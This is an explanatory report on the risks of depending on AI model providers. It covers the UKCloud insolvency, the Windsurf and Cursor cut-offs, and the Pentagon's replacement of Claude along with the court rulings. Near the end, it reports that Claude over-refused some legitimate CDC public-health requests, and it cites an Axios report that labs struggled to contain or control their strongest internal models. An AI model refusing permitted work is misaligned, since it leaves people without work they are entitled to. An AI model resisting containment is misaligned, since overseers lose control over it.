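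UKCloud's directors themselves asked the court to wind the company up, according to EY's *UKCloud Limited (“UKC”) and Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited (“VIG”)*. The court ordered a compulsory liquidation, in which an officer closes the company and sells its assets for the creditors. It gave the job to Gareth Allen, an Official Receiver, a civil servant at the government's Insolvency Service. At Allen's request, the court then appointed two partners from the accountants EY as special managers to help run the business.

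| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 October 2022 | The court winds up UKCloud. The managers promise customers "business as usual" on their existing terms |
| 7 November | A small customer learns that its charges have risen about sevenfold, counting from 1 November |
| 18 November | That customer's higher bill falls due |
| 6 December | The date to which customers understood that the government was covering losses |
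| 20 December | The Official Receiver is still running the service |
| By 22 February 2023 | All the cloud services have ended and all customers have moved |
| 31 March 2023 | The last staff have lost their jobs |

#### Who paid to keep it running

A liquidator who keeps a failed company trading runs up new bills for wages, power and suppliers, and customers can sue if something goes wrong. Few would take that on without a guarantee. The Cabinet Office gave two. It would cover Allen's costs and expenses and pay any claims made against him over his work as liquidator (Quin, 2022, *Notification of Contingent Liabilities*). Its minister, Jeremy Quin, announced the guarantees to Parliament the day after the court order. He said that protecting services this way "would not have been possible under a normal liquidation process".

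The government paid £20 million on the first day. It had estimated that the cost might reach £40 million, according to a Cabinet Office letter to a parliamentary committee (2024). By April 2024 the Official Receiver had repaid £2.5 million, nobody had claimed on the second guarantee, and the final cost was still unknown because the asset sale was not finished.

Quin had told Parliament that customers might face new prices in return for short-term service, and in November the managers raised charges to about seven times the contract rate. In Trendall's example, a monthly bill of £50,000 would rise to more than £350,000. The managers warned that they could not guarantee service to anyone who did not pay. The health service supplier that spoke to Computing faced an extra £100,000. Its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice of any price change, but the new rate had started a week before the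 letter arrived.

The Official Receiver's office explained that he had to cover the cost of serving UKCloud's customers. The same executive believed, after talking to officials, that the Cabinet Office supported the increase because it made the managers less likely to draw on public money. This is one unnamed person's reading, but it makes sense under the arrangement, because every pound customers paid reduced what the guarantee had to cover. The increase was probably also large because many customers had already left. Data centres cost nearly as much to run half empty as full, so the remaining customers had to share the whole bill.

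#### How long the move took

The health service supplier had studied a move before the collapse and concluded that it would need three months. Officials first assured it of six weeks of service. If the service had stopped then, the supplier would have been about halfway through its planned move. The service actually lasted between eight and seventeen weeks after the court order. The Official Receiver was still providing it on 20 December, according to the Insolvency Service's newsletter (2022). Every customer had left by 22 February, according to the Insolvency Service's notice for creditors, *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*.

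The staff made the longer period possible. The Insolvency Service (2023) does not name the company in its annual report, but the dates and managers match. The Official Receiver kept employees on to move customers' accounts, shut down the platform and destroy about 22,000 devices that held data. Destroying the devices protected police and defence records from whoever bought the equipment, but customers who had not copied their data by then could never retrieve it.

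Quin (2023), in *Contingent Liabilities*, told Parliament that all customers had moved "with no unexpected disruptions to public services". The government had an interest in saying so, and "unexpected" does not rule out planned interruptions. Still, the rescue probably did work for the public, because hospitals and police forces would have had trouble hiding a serious failure. It worked less well for the small suppliers who had to find the money within days.

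### What it would take for a frontier model

An insolvency officer can keep a service running only with legal control of the company, technical access to its systems, and money to pay the staff, the power bill and the owner of the computers. UKCloud's liquidator had all of this from the first day, thanks to the Cabinet Office. When the court wound up Assent Building Compliance, a British building-inspection company, the Insolvency Service warned customers that the Official Receiver had neither the access nor the funding to supply their documents directly. Customers had until 31 January 2026 to download the documents through links.

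American law gives a bankrupt company more chance to carry on, but the company still needs cash. iLearningEngines, which sold AI software to businesses, entered bankruptcy on 20 December 2024 and funded itself with money its lenders had a claim on. It looked for a new loan to keep trading during bankruptcy but found none. Eight weeks after filing, it dismissed all its employees, and the court moved it into liquidation on 6 March 2025, according to ElevenFlo, which tracks bankruptcies.

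UKCloud, which had yearly revenue of about £38 million, needed £20 million from the Cabinet Office to wind down over a few months. A frontier provider would need far more. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in the summer of 2026. If answering customers' requests costs a third of that, which is an assumption, four months of service would cost about $4.4 billion, well over a hundred times what the Cabinet Office advanced. The British government also had a reason to pay, because UKCloud's customers were British public bodies. A frontier provider's customers are spread over the world, so no single government would have the same reason to cover them all.

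Customers could cover much of that cost, however. A liquidator could stop training new models at once, which would remove one of the largest expenses, and could cut off people who use the chatbot for free. If the remaining customers paid more for each answer than the computing behind it cost, the API could cover its costs for a while. UKCloud's liquidator, by contrast, could not cover the costs at the contract prices.

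The cloud companies would have a lot of influence over how long it lasted. Amazon gave Builder.ai a generous deal on an $88 million debt, but a cloud company that has just lost money on a customer may want payment in advance. However, Microsoft, Amazon and Google also resell frontier models and would lose that income if the models disappeared, so they have better reasons than any government to pay for a frontier model's last months, at least for the versions they resell. A smaller developer whose models no cloud company resells would not have that support.

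A price rise like UKCloud's would affect some customers far more than others. If the model costs two cents a letter, the hypothetical home insurer with 600 claim letters a day pays $12 a day. Seven times that is $84, much less than the wages of the ten clerks who would otherwise register letters by hand. The insurer should pay without arguing and use the time to bring in a second model. A software company that spends a third of its revenue on the same API could not survive the increase for long, and would have to switch providers within days or pass the cost on to its customers.

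Model providers often sell prepaid API credit, and customers can lose what they haven't used if the provider becomes insolvent. Unused credit is generally an ordinary unsecured debt, so customers are repaid only after secured lenders like Builder.ai's and may get little or nothing back. Buying credit a month at a time is less convenient and may mean losing a discount, but it limits the loss to a month's spending.

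## Windsurf and Cursor: a provider stops supplying a customer

A provider with plenty of money and working servers can still decide to stop serving a particular customer. Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's supply in June 2025, and OpenAI gave notice in August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor. Both products are code editors with AI built in. A programmer picks a model from a menu, the editor sends the model the request and the relevant code, and the editor's maker pays the provider. In both cases, the provider acted after one of its competitors moved to buy the editor's maker.

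### Windsurf, June 2025

Bloomberg reported in early May 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 without giving Windsurf direct access to it. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was withdrawing almost all of the company's direct access to the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models* (Blumberg, 2025) reports that Windsurf had less than five days' notice.

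Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that week that the main reason for cutting Windsurf's access was its reported purchase by OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. But OpenAI did not own Windsurf at that point and never acquired it. Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, which is believable, since a company short of chips would sensibly start by cutting supply to a customer it expected to lose.

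Windsurf had offered to pay for all the capacity it needed. Its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its later owner, Cognition, describes how it hurriedly rationed Claude. Some other companies that run Claude on their own servers could supply Windsurf, but not with enough for every user at a few days' notice. So Windsurf kept the Claude 3 models for paying subscribers and removed them from free accounts and trials. Anyone could still use Claude in the editor by entering an Anthropic API key and paying Anthropic directly. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw users to it.

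A second route to the same model therefore helped, but only as far as it had spare capacity. A customer who plans to use a cloud company's copy of a model should reserve some capacity there beforehand, or at least know how quickly the company can raise the customer's limit.

OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, reportedly in part because OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed over Microsoft's rights to Windsurf's technology. Google then hired Mohan and some of the researchers and paid about $2.4 billion, mostly for a licence to the technology. Three days later Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent called Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company. On 16 July Cognition announced that all paying Windsurf users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

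The cut-off lasted about six weeks and ended when the reason for it had gone. A business that moved its programmers to another editor in June would have been escaping a temporary problem, though it could not have known that. The move might not have been a mistake, because the business would also have avoided the weekend in July when Windsurf lost its chief executive.

### Cursor, August 2026

SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). SpaceX already owned xAI, whose Grok models compete directly with OpenAI's GPT. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract giving Cursor access to its models, and proposed 12 November, 76 days later, as the last day.

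OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of owner, and that 76 days was the longest notice it allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It also said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

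Musk replied on X that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its traffic. Many people on X doubted the 5% figure. Truell had good reason to choose a measure that made the share look small, and the share depends heavily on whether the count includes small automatic requests such as code completion.

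Even if the 5% is right, it is an average. Every Cursor user may have sent one request in twenty to GPT, in which case few would notice the loss, or one user in twenty may have relied on GPT for everything. A company with 200 programmers on Cursor would need its own usage records to know which was true of its own staff.

OpenAI kept supplying the models Cursor already had but refused to add new ones, starting with Astra, which it was about to release. The refusal took effect well before November, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by October. On 17 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra's successor second among all models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, and Anthropic had promised to keep supplying Cursor, so Cursor's users still had a supplier of leading models.

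It is unclear when the supply ended. The proposed date was 12 November, but OpenAI warned users that Cursor might end access sooner. According to tbreak, Truell said the two companies' teams were talking. Cursor's customers were not part of those talks and had to plan around a date that either company could still change.

#### What Cursor's users could do

OpenAI offered users three ways to keep using its models inside the editor. They could enter an OpenAI API key, which replaces Cursor's contract with their own. They could connect an account at a company that resells the models, such as Amazon or Microsoft. Or they could install Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, as an extension and sign in with a ChatGPT subscription or an API key.

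An API key or a reseller's account works only for chat and for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) running on the programmer's own computer. Neither works for code completion, Cursor's automatic choice of model, scheduled tasks, or agents on Cursor's servers. A programmer who asks GPT a few questions a day could switch to either in minutes, but a team whose agents fix bugs overnight on Cursor's servers would have to choose another model there or rebuild the job elsewhere.

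OpenAI charges for API use separately from any Cursor or ChatGPT subscription, so a company would get a new bill that grows with use. Its finance department would have to approve a new supplier, and its security staff would have to decide who holds the API keys. In a large company, these steps can take longer than the technical work.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) suggested that anyone not attached to GPT could simply stay with Cursor and pick another model. That is reasonable for most individual programmers, but a business should first run its acceptance tests on the replacement, because changing models can change how code behaves in ways that a quick look won't reveal.

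### Which customers run this risk

IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) attributes OpenAI's worry to the risk of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Cursor sends OpenAI's models a lot of difficult programming work, and the answers would make excellent training material for Grok. IDC reports that Musk's admission under oath concerned the use of OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. Nobody has accused Cursor itself of distillation.

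OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Codex competes with Cursor, and the analyst firm expects the withdrawal to send programmers to Codex if they want to use OpenAI's best models in a tool designed for those models. OpenAI's conduct fits either motive. It withheld Astra, the model most worth copying and most likely to attract users to Codex. It let Cursor keep the older models for as long as the contract allowed, which did OpenAI little harm on either count.

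The risk to other customers depends on the provider's motive. A provider concerned only about distillation has little reason to cut off a customer whose owner doesn't train models. But if competition is reason enough, any customer whose product resembles the provider's own is at risk, and providers keep adding products. The Windsurf case supports the view that competition is enough, since Kaplan said that Anthropic saw no future in supplying a direct competitor and did not accuse anyone of copying Claude.

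But Anthropic did not apply that principle to Cursor, although Cursor's new owner also makes a competing model. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. IDC suggests this is because Anthropic uses SpaceX's computing facilities and values them more than it fears the competition. Neither company has confirmed this, but it would fit the capacity shortage Kaplan described in 2025. If IDC is right, Cursor's supply of Claude depends partly on a separate deal between its owner and Anthropic, and a dispute over that deal could affect Cursor's users.

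The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) argues that Cursor lost less than it would have in June, because in July it released Grok 4.5 jointly with its new owner and offered the model on every plan. IDC is more concerned and expects Cursor to depend more on Anthropic. Both could be right, because Grok protects Cursor's business, but programmers who prefer GPT or Claude still have one fewer independent supplier.

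An insurer or a hospital is very unlikely to be cut off like this directly, because it doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic. It could still be affected through its software vendors. The hypothetical home insurer's website assistant comes from a small company that someone could buy next month, and the insurer has no say in that company's contract with its model provider. The insurer can ask the vendor which models the product uses, whether the provider can cancel the contract if the vendor is sold, and whether the product accepts the insurer's own API key.

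Cursor's users had more than two months of public warning before OpenAI's notice, because SpaceX agreed to the purchase in June. Windsurf's users had about a month. When a competitor of the model provider is reported to want to buy a vendor, it is therefore a good time to test a replacement, even though most such reports lead to nothing.

### What the standard terms allow

Cursor had negotiated its own contract, but most organisations accept the provider's standard terms, which give less notice. Anthropic can end its commercial agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids supplying the customer, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

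Suspension stops the service while the contract continues, and it can happen faster than termination. ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* lists such a right at 263 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so AI companies are not unusual in having one. Anthropic's terms let it suspend service over security and legal problems, and they exclude liability for the customer's losses. The 2025 version also allowed suspension when one of Anthropic's own suppliers stopped serving Anthropic.

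OpenAI's business terms give it three separate grounds for limiting or suspending a customer, according to ConductAtlas. The third, preventing harm, leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion.

| Provider | Suspension | Ending the contract | When the customer gets a new owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal requirement, breach of the contract or policies, or to prevent harm | In the 2025 version, the customer could leave on 30 days' notice if an update materially reduced the service | Cursor's negotiated contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel |
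| Anthropic | Security or legal problems, without liability for losses | Anthropic gives 30 days' notice, or none if the law forbids supply | Access ends if the new majority owner is from China or another excluded country |
| Google (Google Cloud, 2025) | At once for security or legal reasons; usually 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage rules | Google gives 30 days' notice | The customer must report the change within 30 days; some versions also let Google cancel |

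Protection also depends on how customers get access to Google's models. The table describes the agreement for Gemini through Google Cloud. Developers who instead get a key from Google's simpler API service have been covered by the Google APIs Terms of Service, which let Google end access at any time for any reason. Two teams in one company can therefore use the same Gemini model while only the team using Google Cloud has a month's protection.

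OpenAI's mid-2025 agreement gave customers a narrow right to leave. They had five business days after hearing of a harmful update to decide, and the right did not cover test features. A newer agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), so customers should check what theirs contains. Five days is enough for an organisation with acceptance tests. The home insurer runs its tests every morning and would know by lunchtime whether an update had caused problems. A company without tests would probably not be ready to decide in time.

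Compensation is unlikely to cover much. ConductAtlas describes a cap on OpenAI's liability tied to twelve months of the customer's spending. At $12 a day, the insurer spends about $4,400 a year on reading letters, so even if it proved that OpenAI had wrongly cut it off, it could recover less than a week's wages for its ten clerks. The EU's rules on switching cloud suppliers don't fill this gap because, according to The Next Web, they protect only customers who choose to leave their provider.

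Thirty days is also a short time to move a complicated system. The health service supplier on UKCloud expected its move to take three months, so even Cursor's 76 days would have been slightly too short.

Windsurf got less than a week's notice, although Anthropic's standard terms provide for 30 days. The contract isn't public, but Anthropic probably either kept it in place and reduced how much Claude Windsurf could use, or had negotiated different terms with Windsurf. Either way, a notice period does little to protect a heavy user unless the contract also guarantees a minimum volume until the notice runs out.

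Providers usually give more time when they retire a product for everyone. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows about six months between its June 2026 notices and the planned end of its Agent Builder product and its older image models. Preview models can be retired with two weeks' notice, and possibly less for safety or compliance reasons. That alone makes it risky to build an important service on a preview model, however good its answers are.

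### Providers that hold back their newest models

Windsurf lost access to the newest Claude model before it lost access to the older ones, and Cursor's contract evidently did not entitle it to Astra. Customers generally buy access to whatever the provider chooses to offer, and a provider could decide not to offer its best model at all.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer think it is safe to release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders think their colleagues can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

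OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Neither company committed to a policy in its reply, but customers should allow for delayed releases and for some models never going on sale.

An organisation whose current model works well would hardly notice a delay in new models. The home insurer needs policy numbers read correctly, and a more capable model would add little. The delay would sooner affect software companies that have promised their customers steady improvement, and anyone who has put off a difficult project until the next model arrives. Plans that depend on better models need a version that works with the models already on sale.

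Internal-only models could also hurt companies like Cursor. If OpenAI used an unreleased model to improve Codex, its competitors would face a better product but could not buy the model behind it, and the standard contract terms would give them no grounds to complain. Customers who only want a dependable fallback might benefit, however. If the leading providers sold weaker models than they could, rivals and open-weight developers could more easily match the models on sale, and customers would have less trouble finding a replacement.

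## The Pentagon replaces Claude, 2026

The Pentagon's own leaders banned Claude after Anthropic refused to permit every lawful military use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose to stop supplying Windsurf and Cursor. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then had 180 days to replace the only frontier model known to be running on its classified networks. The replacement took about seven months, and Anthropic is still fighting the ban in court.

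### Two limits in the contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, which it got through Anthropic's partners, including Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms to let these customers use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still banned two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement.

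The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at first. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, mostly from undisputed facts. With the limits in place, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put similar wording into every AI contract.

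Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Tuesday 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law for directing industry, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's head of policy described the second threat in court papers, and the government did not dispute the account. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

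Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with six months' grace for agencies like the Pentagon. Hegseth posted his own order about an hour later and, as Lawfare noted, the administration had apparently dropped the emergency-powers threat. He signed the formal supply-chain-risk finding on 3 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, which meant by 2 September. (Lin dates that order to 5 March.)

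### The case on each side

The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should not decide how the military uses lawful tools. It said in a statement that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael feared that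 a company with such doubts might disable its software.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision and that surveillance laws did not anticipate how much AI could learn about Americans from scattered data. He said that military decisions belonged to the military and that Anthropic had never tried to restrict a particular operation. Before the ban, he also confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use the executive had questioned.

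A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News report carried by WFMD. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who gets to decide. The Pentagon had a fair point that no commander can phone a supplier in the middle of an operation. But it had worked under the same limits for about a year, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

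### How the ban reached other users

Civilian agencies moved faster than the Pentagon. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service that Friday, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. By the following week the Treasury had removed the models and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency told teams to pause work that used them. On 2 March the health department, which was disabling Claude, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it had no complete list of what relied on the model.

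The rule for contractors kept changing. Hegseth's post barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower, and Amodei read it as covering only Claude's use as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers similarly concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department later told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a military system under a general licence. But the Pentagon's removal order covered all defence contracts, and MeriTalk reported that contractors would have to certify that they no longer used the technology.

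The defence contractor Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and expected little disruption because no part of its work depended on a single model vendor. Other contractors first had to find out where they used Claude. The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) advised them to check products bought from other vendors as well as their own API use. It also warned that a contractor might need to disclose or redo proposals or software it had already produced with Claude, to avoid signing an inaccurate certificate. Replacing the model would not solve that problem, so contractors need records of which work a model helped to produce.

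The ban did not interrupt service to customers with no government work, whereas Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide after the export-control order of June 2026.

### Taking Claude out of the Pentagon

Most of the Pentagon's use of Claude was more routine than the dispute suggested. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software, turning large amounts of information into readable summaries, and had no connection to weapons. But people had built other tools around it. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Air Force Times, that Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace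 the model and rebuild parts of the software. Staff had also made their own agents to search large collections of data, and they expected to lose them.

In March people who knew the systems gave very different estimates of how hard the change would be, partly because they were describing different tasks:

| Task | Estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Installing another model | Minutes, according to a source close to Palantir | The Pentagon had deployed OpenAI's models within weeks, but had yet to move them and others onto all its classified networks |
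| Keeping work going during the change | "Minimal" disruption, according to Michael | Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, and programmers lost Claude Code |
| Regaining the lost capability | About three months | Claude was still in Maven more than six months later |
| Certifying a new system in place of an old one | 12 to 18 months, according to Joe Saunders of the contractor RunSafe Security | The Pentagon removed Claude in about seven months; it is unclear how much of the replacement work it had certified by then |

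The estimate of minutes was right about installation but of little use for planning. Engineers can connect a different model quickly because models exchange text with the software around them. But a prompt that gets a neat table from Claude may get a paragraph from another model. The next program in the chain would then fail, and someone has to find and fix each case. The Pentagon's security reviews added to the delay. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". Saunders sells security services to the government and may see the slowest cases. Still, removing Claude after seven months does not prove him wrong, because staff could go without a tool while its replacement waited for approval.

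Michael had admitted that relying on one provider for classified networks was a problem. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had begun to build a fallback by inviting four frontier companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, to deploy their models. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. The fallback came too late to prevent disruption for users, but it probably shortened it.

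Some people who tried the alternatives were disappointed. One IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. That is one person's impression, and people who have spent months getting used to one model tend to find the next one worse. The Pentagon could have settled the matter by running the same acceptance tests on all the models. A senior official told Reuters that losing Claude Code had frustrated developers, but added that they should not rely on a single tool.

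Kahn also worried about mistakes during the changeover. Experienced users know where Claude tends to go wrong and check for it, but they may not look for the different mistakes a new model makes. An organisation can reduce this risk by running both models side by side for a few weeks and giving staff a list of the new model's typical errors. The Pentagon's 180 days left enough time for that, but the civilian agencies that cut access over a weekend could not compare the models on live work.

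#### Staff who waited

Many people delayed the switch. Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows, a technologist there told Reuters. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". The chief information officer of a federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to another provider and keeping the ability to return to Claude quickly.

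The delay helped some of them. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, and PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that the administration then cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency were beginning to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so even the Pentagon did not apply the ban consistently.

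For most Pentagon users, pausing the migration after Lin's ruling only postponed the work. A second designation, under another law, remained in force, and on 8 April, less than two weeks after the ruling, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it.

The Pentagon was still using Claude when the deadline of 2 September passed. By early October it said it had stopped using Claude, but sources told the BBC that the model had been in Maven as recently as the week before. Both accounts can be true if Palantir moved Maven off Claude in those last days, so use probably ended around the start of October, about four weeks late. The military had used Claude to support operations throughout a war with Iran, despite having declared it a security risk.

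### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had made his finding under two laws. The older, section 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might use that supplier for sabotage or subversion. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it. Anthropic challenged the finding under both laws on 9 March, in California and in Washington.

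Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views on AI, and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a secret way into the military's copies of Claude, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case was also weakened by an email Michael had sent Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after the supply-chain risk finding, saying "we are very close here". Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

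Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

The D.C. Circuit took a view closer to his on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, the judges voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The judges did not doubt that Anthropic meant well. They also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. They treated the lack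 of advance notice as harmless because the Pentagon had since considered Anthropic's objections and rejected them in June.

#### The provider's power over the next version

What the judges wrote about changes to a model matters most to customers of other providers. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch, and Lin accepted this as undisputed. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed Claude, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down the model, or see what users type. The installed model does not change by itself. To alter it, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

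The majority answered that the Pentagon would always need the next version and could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, when he said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic decides through training how each version behaves.

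Each argument holds over a different period. A customer that runs a model on its own machines generally has little to fear from its provider this month. Over two years, its copy falls behind, and it has to accept the provider's next model or find another. Testing helps with that choice, but government lawyers worried about limits that Anthropic might not disclose, and a refusal that appears only in rare situations is hard to find in tests. A customer without a second provider can reject an unsuitable new version, but it is then left with the old one.

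The majority's reasoning could apply to any frontier provider, since all of them shape their models through training. Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, and that a contractor who openly enforces restrictions in its terms does not commit any. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

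The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore remains in force under the 2018 law, although Lin struck down the other designation and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors.

#### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive.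 Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, thinks the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress said about the threats it had in mind. These are reasonable grounds to expect a rehearing, but neither writer can say how long it would take, and appeals in both cases could run for years.

Defence contractors have to plan for the label to remain in the meantime. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for leaving contractors unsure what counts as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, backed Anthropic in court, but its members do have to make these decisions. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely. That may be simplest for a small company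 that earns most of its money from the Pentagon, because keeping two sets of tools apart costs money and one mistake could put a contract at risk. A company as large as Microsoft can afford to separate them.

### When the supplier and the customer disagree about use

Most organisations will never argue with a provider about weapons, but every provider has rules about how customers may use its models, and a mismatch can stop work without a public dispute. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. According to Lin's order, Anthropic and its partners worked promptly to fix the problem. An agency that studies dangerous diseases has good reasons to ask questions that a provider would rather not answer for the public. It should test its real questions before signing a contract and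 get any exceptions in writing.

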